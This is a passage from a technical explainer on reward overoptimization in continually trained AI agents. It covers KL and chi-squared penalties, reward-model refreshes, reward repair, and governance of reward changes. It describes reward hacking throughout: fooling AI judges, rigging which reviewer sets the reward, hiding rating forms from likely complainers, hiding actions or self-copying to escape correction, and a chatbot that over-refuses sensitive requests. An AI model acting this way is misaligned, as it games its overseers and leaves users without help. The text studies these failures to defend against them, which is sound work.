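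The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training also has to find them. An output with a chance of 10⁻¹² would turn up about once in seven years at Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day. Less extreme outputs are much easier to find. In the same example, outputs with rewards above 10,000 have a chance of 10⁻⁸, so they would turn up about four times a day. Raising that chance to 0.5% also lifts the average reward to about 102, with a KL divergence of 0.06 nats.

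Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a chatbot with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and the one ambiguous result, for the larger model on random tokens, was consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model would score extremely highly. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the chatbot and raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point.

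Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. In practice they probably aren't independent, which may be why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

Rewards taken directly from the world are more worrying than these reward models. Kwa and colleagues give financial returns as a known example of heavy tails. Revenue per customer and views per post are plausibly heavy-tailed too, since a single large contract or viral video can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Whether heavy tails make the KL penalty ineffective depends on how much the agent controls the extreme results. The theorem concerns the average reward of each output, so if posts go viral mostly by luck, the extreme results only add noise. If certain posts reliably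 go viral, the agent can get most of its total reward from them even if it rarely makes them.

Developers can prevent the problem by capping the reward. With a cap of 100 in the example, changing one output in 20,000 adds at most 0.005 to the average reward. Researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped changes in the score to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can be a mistake. A trading agent with capped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. A cap is safest where extreme values are more likely to be errors than real successes.

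### Small divergences and large harms

When the reward has a ceiling, a policy can also cause serious harm while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays small. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful action from one in a billion under the reference policy to one in a thousand. The divergence increases by only about 0.013 nats, but a service handling 400 million requests a day would take that action 400,000 times a day instead of less than once.

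The penalty also depends on the reference policy being trustworthy. A language model's reference policy usually starts out as an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an agent that stays close to the imitation may not stay close to the people. Suppose a careful engineer would never delete a live database, but a model trained to imitate the engineer gives deletion a one in 10,000 chance because it has too little data to rule it out. An agent that copies the model exactly, including that chance of deletion, incurs no KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from the engineer is infinite.

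The paper's main theorem is about new situations. An ideal imitator must give non-negligible probability to people behaving normally until some unprecedented event and then switching to a different, simple pattern, since nothing in its data contradicts this. An agent can therefore incur a one-time KL penalty to switch to a simple, high-reward policy after the event, and then follow it with almost no further penalty. The one-time penalty depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the event and the reward, and not directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and their number falls extremely slowly. An agent in an endless loop will encounter many of these unprecedented events.

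Cohen and colleagues looked for this pattern in Mixtral, a language model from 2023. One copy played a student, and an agent built on another copy played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The agent had a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation, rather than a penalty. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model rated as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the silence had begun, the original model also gave a high probability to more silence. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

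Making the conversations longer without raising the KL budget lowered the divergence per token but didn't make silent turns less common. With a budget of 20 nats, they became more common. Teams that monitor KL per token could see that figure improve while the behavior stays the same or gets worse. The experiment shows that an agent can turn a small KL budget into a lasting change of behavior. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, which concerns an idealized imitator, and silence earned a high reward here only because of a quirk in the scoring.

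Resetting the reference adds to this problem because, after a few cycles, the reference is an agent already trained on outcomes, with whatever habits it learned from them, rather than an imitation of people.

Cohen and colleagues instead suggest a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. If one plausible model gives some chance that the engineer deletes the database and another gives none, the reference assigns that action zero probability. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Any agent within a certain KL divergence of this reference is at least that close to the real person, provided the true model is among the plausible ones. Nobody knows how to compute such a reference efficiently. A live agent that keeps meeting new situations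 could also ask for help often, although in theory the requests eventually become rare.

### Limiting the states a policy reaches

A penalty on actions can miss harm that builds up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. At each step, the trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the original policy, so their actions look similar, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A coding agent that is slightly more inclined to patch a problem than to fix it could similarly damage a codebase over several months.

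Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of P/Q − 1 under the current policy, where P and Q are the frequencies under the current and original policies. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

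with each gain in standard deviations and r the correlation between the two rewards under the original policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy has risen by 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a guarantee of this kind.

The chi-squared divergence penalizes outputs that used to be very rare much more heavily than KL does. In the heavy-tail example, the policy that was 0.0008 nats from the reference has a χ² of about 2,500. Moving the threshold from one million to one billion makes the KL almost vanish but leaves χ² at about 2,500. χ² is only a partial solution, because with a still heavier tail, such as x^−1.5, it would also shrink toward zero as the threshold rises. The formula above also requires a finite standard deviation,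 which rewards with either tail lack.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in simulators where they knew the true reward. All the scores are negative, and higher is better:

| Simulator | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |

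The KL penalty prevented the disastrous results in the "no penalty" column, but it clearly improved on the original policy only in the traffic simulator. The χ² penalty improved on the original policy in all three environments. These results use the best coefficient for each penalty, and choosing it required the true reward, which developers of a live agent don't have. The distinction between states and actions also disappears when developers score a chatbot on single replies. In that setting, χ² did slightly better than KL, scoring 16.94 against 16.81.

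This method would be harder to use in a live loop. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network to distinguish states reached by the current policy from states reached by the original one. In a simulator, they can run the original policy whenever they like. A company would have to keep serving the old version to some users or rely on old records. When programmers move to a new library, the estimated divergence would rise even if the agent had done nothing to cause the move. The correlation r would also go out of date, because it describes how well the proxy worked on the original policy's behavior.

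## Refreshing the reward model with new data

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to behavior that the reward model was trained on. Developers can also refresh the reward model by training it on the policy's new behavior. If the refreshed model can distinguish good outputs from bad ones among those the policy now produces, training can safely go further than it could with the old model. When training continues indefinitely, developers have to keep refreshing the reward model.

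### The steps of a refresh

Developers sample outputs from the current policy, usually two or more for the same prompt, such as two edits for one programming request. People then judge which output is best. The developers hold back some of these judgments, perhaps a tenth, and retrain the reward model on the rest, usually along with the older data. If the new reward model matches the held-back judgments more often than the old one, and whoever is responsible for it approves, the training software switches to it.

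Switching reward models can itself change how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy, because a reward model's scores have no natural scale. If the new scores are spread twice as widely as the old ones, a penalty with β = 0.1 constrains the policy only as much as β = 0.05 did before. Rescaling the new scores to match the old spread avoids this.

When the reward model predicts a real-world outcome, nobody has to judge the results to produce labels, but the labels can arrive late. If it predicts whether an edit will survive for 30 days, the first new labels take 30 days to arrive. The loop in the earlier example peaked after ten days and would lose its whole gain before then, so the reward model would need faster judgments in the meantime.

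Regular refreshes go back at least to 2022, when Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their chatbot's reward model and policy about once a week (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Their reward models had become unreliable at high scores, probably because people had judged few answers that good. Answers from the latest policy filled this gap. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, so they collected answers from several checkpoints at once.

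Bai and colleagues tested whether the fresh data was better, and not just more plentiful, by comparing two policies whose reward models had each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model's comparisons all came from early models, while the other's came in equal parts from early models, best-of-n sampling, and policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

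The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of held-out comparisons from the early models, but on only 67% of those from the refreshed policies. Good answers are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, so a lower score on the newest data doesn't mean a refresh has failed. Developers need to test the old and new reward models on the same judgments to tell whether it has.

### What repeated refreshes add

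Gao and colleagues extended their overoptimization formula to this case. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stretches, with a new reward model for each. One stretch contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This rests on two assumptions: α and β stay the same in every round, and distances add up from one round to the next. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a policy that travels to d = 20 ends up with these gains:

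| Reward models used in turn (k) | Distance covered with each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no refresh) | 20 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 14.5 |

The gain per unit of distance depends only on how far the policy moves between refreshes. With a new reward model every 2 units, the policy gains about 0.72 per unit for as long as the loop runs. If training speeds up and the policy moves 4 units between refreshes, the gain drops to 0.45 per unit, and at 12.2 units it falls to zero. The refresh schedule should therefore be based on how far the policy has moved rather than on elapsed time.

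If the team stops refreshing the reward model, it eventually loses the gains from earlier refreshes. In the loop that took ten days to reach its peak, 2 units of distance take about four and a half days, so ten reward models last about 45 days. If the team keeps using the tenth one after that, the gain rises slowly for another five or six days and then falls. By about day 113, the gain from all ten rounds is gone.

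The formula also predicts that the gain rises without limit as refreshes become more frequent, which can't be right. When d = 20 and k is at least 57, the predicted gain exceeds the ceiling of √2 × d that Aouad and colleagues proved. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail at some point but did not determine where. They also note that refreshing doesn't help with the errors that α captures, such as when outputs score well because of random noise.

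### A test over four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated refreshes with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but for most methods the improvements shrank after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The shrinking improvements fit poorly with a formula in which every round adds the same amount.

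Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Training on only the newest ones, or on a fixed-size sample from every round, took less compute but was less effective. Averaging the reward models from several rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least for small reward models.

The policy's starting point in each round mattered even more. The most reliable method was to restart from the original model each round and train it against the new reward model, as Bai and colleagues had done. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it never recovered from the overoptimization of the first two rounds, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its outputs were so uniform that the better reward model had little variation to reward. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but didn't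 fix the worst cases.

A live loop normally continues from the latest policy, which is the method that failed here. The experiment was a harsh test, since each round ran for 6,000 steps, well past the peak. A loop that refreshes its reward model before the peak may never need to recover from overoptimization. But a team that discovers overoptimization late will probably need to go back to an older checkpoint as well as train a new reward model.

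### How much data a larger KL budget needs

A team planning a refresh also has to decide how many judgments to collect. Aouad and colleagues derive a law for this. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats, the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K).

The log M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and, in the paper's model, provide no information about any others. The most a policy can do is pick the best of those 2M, which limits the gain to about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations, as in best-of-n sampling. In practice, many comparisons are irrelevant to a given request, since a judgment about database code is little help in judging web design. The paper therefore multiplies M by the fraction of outputs relevant to a typical prompt to get an effective number of comparisons.

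The gain is limited by the KL budget or the logarithm of the effective number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so the two should be roughly equal. With 10,000 effective comparisons, the budget should be about 9 nats. Doubling it to 18 nats takes 10,000 squared, or 100 million, effective comparisons. Because the gain grows with the square root, it rises by only about 41%.

In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for the smallest reward model. That is barely more than the 99.0% explained by a plain logarithm, though the square root fit the larger reward models better. Returns diminish steeply under either formula, and a straight line explained only 57% of the variation. Growth was similarly slow when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

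### Why refreshes can beat this law

The two formulas seem to contradict each other. With ten reward models and d = 20, the formula from Gao and colleagues gives a gain of 14.5 standard deviations. Reaching that gain would take about 10⁴⁵ comparisons under the formula from Aouad and colleagues.

The theorem assumes that developers choose which outputs to compare without knowing anything about their rewards, as when they draw every pair from the original policy in advance. A refresh breaks this assumption because the outputs come from a policy that earlier judgments have improved. Suppose the developers want an edit that is 6 standard deviations better than the original average. They would need about a billion attempts to find one by sampling from the original policy. If training has raised the average by 4 standard deviations without changing the spread, such an edit is only 2 standard deviations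 above the new average, and they would need about 44 attempts.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument for DPO. A fixed dataset limits learning to the information it contains, whereas each batch from an improved policy is more informative than the last, so learning converges much faster.

In practice, the spread doesn't stay the same. As a policy's outputs become more alike, exceptional ones become rarer, which may partly explain why the gains in the four-round experiment shrank. Aouad and colleagues leave comparisons chosen along the way to future work, so nobody has yet proved a law for refreshes. For now, their result is best read as a limit on what one batch of old data can support, however cleverly a team uses it. The formula from Gao and colleagues explains why new batches help, but its figure of 14.5 is too optimistic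 for planning.

### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

When a reward is mostly right but wrong about one or two things, retraining on everything is wasteful and can disturb the parts that work. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the original reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward and ask whether a complete attempt by that policy is better than one by a trusted but mediocre reference policy. A policy that exploits the reward tends to lose these comparisons, which reveals what needs correcting.

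Training the correction balances three aims. The corrected reward should agree with the judgments. Where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, the correction should stay near zero. Where the original was wrong, the correction should lower the score of the worse attempt and leave the better one alone. This last aim is based on the assumption that people who write rewards tend to score some behavior they didn't foresee too highly. The aim's influence fades over the rounds in case the assumption is wrong.

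One test used a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. Every tomato looks watered when the agent stands on a certain square, so under the original reward the agent learned to go there and neglect the plants. The other tests used traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators like those in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. After two rounds of repair, the method beat every alternative in three of the four environments and matched the best alternative in the traffic simulator. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, which needed many more judgments. The repaired policies also outperformed the reference policy in all four environments.

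The judgments were simulated from the true reward, so the results are evidence of how the method performs with good judges. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the finished rewards for longer than before. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but eventually got worse in the insulin simulator. A repaired reward therefore still needs monitoring if training on it continues indefinitely. For a coding assistant, this kind of repair would suit a narrow fault such as the needless clarifying questions, if people can compare whole sessions.

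### Training the reward model alongside the policy

If refreshes have to keep pace with the policy, developers could update the reward model at every training step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for math problems with known answers. A fixed answer-checking program is too strict to be an ideal reward. When it marks an answer correct, it is right 96% of the time, but it recognizes only 63% of correct answers, mostly because it can't parse unusual formats. Cooper therefore scores the policy with a reward model and uses the program to supply that model with reliable examples.

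At each step, the system picks one of the policy's answers that the program has marked correct. A second language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program checks that it really is wrong. The reward model then learns to score the original above the altered version. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was as follows:

| Policy | Before training | Checking program as reward | Fixed reward model | Cooper |
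|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.9% | 57.5% | 38.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy collapsed after about 120 steps, while its reward rose to nearly the maximum. Continually updating the reward model prevented this, but it beat the checking program alone by only half a percentage point. The result is therefore much better evidence that updating makes a reward model usable than that a reward model is needed where a program can check the answer.

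Updating made the reward model far harder to exploit, but its accuracy on a standard test stayed at around 89.7% throughout, so a fixed test set again failed to measure what mattered. The method also needs a source of correct answers that the policy can't fool. Hong and colleagues name this as a main limitation, and it rules out most outcomes of live use. A test suite could provide correct answers for some code, but no program can check whether a programmer will be glad of an edit next month.

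### New hacks after a refresh

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retrained a reward model on known hacks. The model scored replies by an AI counselor, and its original version had encouraged habits such as stacking several questions into one. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. Each new comparison paired a reply free of the known habits with one that showed at least one of them. They then trained a new policy against the retrained model. As before, the policy's score on an outside counseling benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, but the habits it picked up were mostly different.

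The old reward model was 78.5% accurate on held-out comparisons and the new one was 78.6% accurate, so that check would not have predicted the new habits or the disappearance of the old ones. A stronger check is to train a policy against the new reward model for a while before the switch and have people judge the results. The experiment is a weak test of refreshing in one respect, because the 15,000 labels came from a list of habits and the old reward model's scores. People reading the replies might have noticed problems not on the list.

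### Errors that a refresh repeats

A refresh makes the reward model match the judges more closely, so it can't correct their errors. If reviewers tend to prefer code with confident comments because they can't spot the bugs in it, 100,000 more of their judgments will teach the reward model that preference more accurately. Adding more reviewers averages out individual mistakes but not a weakness they all share. Using the current policy's outputs may make the problem worse, because training has selected them for scoring well under a model of those same reviewers.

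Developers can also ask the judges the wrong question. To find weaknesses in their chatbot, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the more harmful of two answers. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few examples of very good answers to harmful requests, such as ones that explain the problem and try to change the person's mind. The policy learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything slightly sensitive, and often recommended therapy. More of the same kind of data would not have helped, and the researchers planned to ask for the best answer instead.

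Automatic labels have the same weakness. Every refresh will repeat an error like the plugin's ten-second limit until the developers change what the plugin measures. With human reviewers, letting them run the code or giving them more time may fix the problem.

### When human labels run short

A weekly refresh with 10,000 new five-minute judgments would take about 21 people working full time. A team that can't afford this can choose its comparisons more carefully. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes research on active reward modeling, which picks the most informative comparisons for people to label. For example, if five reward models all score the same edit higher, a human judgment will probably add little, but if they split three to two, the comparison is worth labeling. Because all five models may make the same mistake, the team should still pick some comparisons at random.

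Language models can also replace human judges. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys substitutes for human labels, including preferences written by another language model, preferences from an earlier checkpoint of the model in training, and votes among several reward models. The earlier checkpoint is the riskiest of these in a continual learning loop, because it may already have the habit the refresh is supposed to remove. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's outputs at each step without outside labels. This may keep the reward model's scores consistent as the policy changes, but it adds no new information about what people want. Human checks on a random sample would show whether any of these substitutes is drifting.

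Baldo and colleagues add penalties to an unchanged reward model as problems appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs and may describe one bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model then checks every new output for all the habits described so far, and each one it finds lowers the reward by 0.5 points. Late in training, the counseling model averaged 3.84 on the outside benchmark with these penalties and 3.39 without them. A model trained to write stories scored 60.8 with the penalties and 56.0 without them. The method is quick enough for a live loop, but it can only penalize a habit that has already appeared in several outputs, and only if the language model identifies it as bad.

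The remaining option is to change the policy more slowly. If a team can do only one proper refresh a month, it can lower the learning rate or strengthen the KL penalty so that the reward model stays reliable for the policy's outputs until the next refresh. It can also hold the reference policy fixed between refreshes and reset it only after a new reward model has passed its checks. The agent would learn more slowly from its users, but it would train less on scores that nobody has checked.

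## Deciding who maintains the reward model and who may change it

Someone has to carry out and approve each refresh of the reward model for as long as training continues, which may be indefinitely. The developer, the business that deploys the agent, its users, an AI judge or the agent itself could each do part of this work. They have different information, and most could benefit from a reward that is slightly wrong.

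### Five possible maintainers

The developer has the widest view because it holds records from every customer, along with the training code and test results. It can also change a reward within hours. But it may never learn whether a change caused problems in a customer's business six months later. It also profits from usage and retention, which can rise while the product gets worse. Meta's chatbot, for example, became less helpful as training brought it more "Love" reactions. If the developer stops maintaining the reward model while training continues, the true reward eventually falls.

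A business that deploys the agent, such as a shop with an AI sales assistant, knows which customers returned their purchases. It can change the weight on a sale or a complaint in minutes, but it may lack the data and expertise to build a new reward model. If it neglects the weights, the assistant will keep following outdated priorities. The business's interests can also conflict with its customers'. If the shop counts an abandoned refund request as a success, the assistant will learn to make refunds difficult. Recommender systems have a milder version of this problem. Microsoft explains that optimizing their click rate promotes clickbait, so operators set weights by hand for actions such as likes and replies, and these fixed weights may not suit everyone.

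Users know best whether the agent helped them. They can react within seconds, but each user sees only a few of the agent's actions and none of the logs. Some want things that the designers would not reward, like the simulated student in the OpenClaw-RL experiments who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written. Most users have no reason to keep giving feedback. Once they stop, the remaining ratings come from people who are unusually pleased or annoyed, and a poorly designed pipeline may count missing ratings as satisfaction.

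An AI judge can read every output as it appears, but it sees only what the pipeline shows it. It gains nothing from a distorted reward, but the policy being trained can exploit its errors. For example, models learned to fool one judge with invented HTML tags. An outage is easy to notice. It is more dangerous if the judge keeps producing scores that no longer mean much, or if its supplier replaces it with a version that grades differently. *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that using AI systems to supervise others is unlikely to help with a future kind of agent that learns mostly by reinforcement.

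The agent has the most detailed record of its work and can act fastest. It also has the most to gain, since any loosening of the reward directly raises its score. If it is responsible for collecting feedback, it may score higher by never asking for any.

### User feedback on top of real-world measurements

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose dividing the work of maintaining the reward model between users and software. They want agents to learn from measured consequences, because a person who eats a cake can judge it better than an expert who approved the recipe in advance. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit each user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network.

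Optimization then happens on two levels. The agent maximizes the current combination of measurements, while a slower process changes the combination to improve the user's feedback. A little human data could then guide a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming those goals. They argue that people could often correct a bad reward step by step, before it did great damage, but concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

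Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a capable agent could exploit both levels. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and get good ratings by pressuring the user. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards from 100 measurements a "100-dimensional snake pit". Adjusting how the measurements are combined wouldn't help if every available combination rewarded something dangerous.

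Silver and Sutton rely on what Byrnes calls the usual debugging loop, in which developers watch what an agent does, turn it off if they don't like what they see, change the reward and try again. Cursor's repair of its invalid tool calls is an example. Byrnes accepts that this works today, and in a comment below the post he expected it to keep working on systems like OpenAI's 2025 model o3. It would fail once an agent could foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its actions. Developers would also be too late to correct some actions, such as an agent copying itself to another computer.

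The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will still be able to change the reward when agents become much more capable. Silver and Sutton offer no mechanism to ensure this. Byrnes gives examples of how rewards could go wrong but does not prove that every combination would. Silver and Sutton's proposal is a sensible way to use feedback for a coding assistant whose developers can still see and reverse its mistakes, but it is much weaker as a plan for agents that can influence the people giving that feedback.

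### When the agent can predict the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximize it. The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. The same problem can arise with a coding assistant.

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether a project calls for quick patches or careful fixes. It can ask the manager or the engineer, and it adopts the rule that person gives. Patches are easy, so it expects a reward of 0.9 under the speed rule and 0.4 under the care rule. If it already knows the manager will say "speed" and the engineer will say "care", it gets more reward by asking the manager. It learns nothing from the answer and has in effect picked its own reward function.

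Now suppose the manager takes longer to reply, which lowers the score by 0.2 under either rule. Asking the manager still gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, compared with 0.4 for asking the engineer. The assistant therefore asks the manager in order to be judged by the easier rule, even though asking the engineer would score 0.2 higher whether the speed rule or the care rule were correct.

To describe this in general, Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process by P(R | h), the probability it assigns to reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent chooses a policy π to maximize

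V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

The history appears twice in the inner sum. It determines how well the agent did, R(h), and which reward function applies, P(R | h). An agent can therefore raise V by improving its work or by influencing the choice of R.

A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function it arrives at,

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onward. Otherwise it is riggable. A process is uninfluenceable if some fact about the world settles the reward function and the agent's observations are only evidence about that fact:

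P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where μ stands for a possible state of the world. The agent can find out more about μ, but nothing it does changes which reward function goes with each μ.

The assistant's question can have any of these properties, depending on what it expects to hear:

| Expected answers | Chance of the speed rule if it asks the manager | Chance if it asks the engineer | Learning process |
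|---|---|---|---|
| Manager says "speed", engineer says "care" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both give the same answer, equally likely to be either | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

In the middle row, the assistant can't push the result toward speed on average. But when the two people disagree, the rule still depends on whom the assistant asks, not on any fact about the project. In the last row, the assistant learns the same fact from either person.

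The table also shows why a process can get worse without anyone changing it. Over months of work, a live agent can learn how each reviewer tends to answer. Once it can predict their answers, a question that belonged in the middle row moves to the top row.

### What each property guarantees

When the assistant waited for the manager, it accepted a guaranteed loss under every possible reward function. If a process is unriggable, the best policy never does this. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a kind of converse, that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept such a loss.

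Unriggable processes still allow some manipulation. In one example from the paper, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses.

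An uninfluenceable process rules this out, because the agent's actions don't affect which reward function is correct. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the reverse holds for average rewards if the set of possible worlds is rich enough. Neither property makes the reward a good one, since the assistant will still learn a bad rule if the manager and engineer agree on it.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose that in an hour people will write the agent's reward function on paper and seal it in an envelope. An agent told to maximize whatever the envelope contains could write its own reward function and put that in the envelope. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximize what people would have written had they never turned it on. More generally, the designers choose a default policy and define the correct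 reward as the one the process would have reached if the agent had followed that policy.

They tested this in a small grid world where an agent could collect money, worth 10 if its career was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its career was medicine. Every move cost 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. They compared an ordinary agent with one that used the default-policy method:

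| What the parents will say | Ordinary agent's own estimate | Its true reward | Reward with the default-policy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known in advance) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known in advance) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, all four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent wasted moves asking the mother a question whose answer it could predict. In the second, it avoided both parents, because until it asked, the money still counted for half its value. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer, though he was wrong half the time.

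The second case is the most worrying for live agents. An assistant that decides when to show a rating form could score better by hiding it from users likely to complain.

Today's training loops give some protection against more elaborate rigging of the reward model. If the current reward model scores each action immediately, an action that would make the next reward model more lenient earns no extra reward. This protection weakens when training credits an action with rewards that arrive after the reward model's next update, as it might for an agent that works on one project for months.

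The main drawback of an uninfluenceable process is its inflexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, developers must settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But a live loop and the proposal by Silver and Sutton both need people to correct the reward, so developers can't fully have both flexibility and an uninfluenceable process. They can still keep the power to change the reward while removing the agent's easiest ways of steering it. In the earlier example, the software could choose at random between the manager and the engineer. The assistant could then no longer pick the easier judge, though it might still influence the answer by how it worded the question.

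### Dividing the work

The developer is usually the best choice to run the reward channel, because it alone can see the whole of it. But the people who approve changes should not be the ones whose bonuses or targets depend on the numbers those changes would raise. They also need the authority to block a release, since a company can overrule its testers when user ratings look good, as OpenAI did in 2025. One workable division is:

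| Change | Who may propose it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a signal | Developer or deploying business | Independent reviewer at the developer, with the business's consent |
| Rule for discarding records | Developer's engineers | Independent reviewer and a second engineer |
| Refreshed reward model or new AI judge | Training team | Independent reviewer, after comparing old and new on the same human judgments |
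| Pause in training | Anyone on duty | No approval needed |

Discard rules need a second engineer because their effect on the reward is easy to miss, as it was at Cursor. Users, AI judges and the agent can all report problems that lead to a proposal, but the agent should not be allowed to edit the channel or influence who judges its work.

Pausing training should be much easier than changing the reward. If a review takes a day and training produces a new version every five hours, a faulty reward will shape about five more versions before anyone fixes it. During a pause, customers can keep using the last approved version.

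For each change, the log should record the old and new rules, the reason, the data used, the test results and who approved it. It should also list every policy version trained under each reward. Without that list, engineers who find a fault can't tell which checkpoints are safe to restore.

Some events should trigger an unscheduled review. The clearest is a proxy reward that rises while human ratings of a random sample fall. Others are a jump in discarded records, a drop in how often the agent asks for feedback, and feedback that increasingly comes from a few lenient reviewers. If the reward model isn't refreshed on schedule, training should pause automatically, so that the agent doesn't keep learning from an old model after the maintainer quits or runs out of money.

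### Legal duties for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants but not, in general, coding assistants. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. For example, if a hiring system ranks older applicants low, managers will interview few of them, and the next round of training data will contain few older people who did well. Developers must also take measures against any such loops that remain. The article also calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate, which could cover outsiders who submit false feedback.

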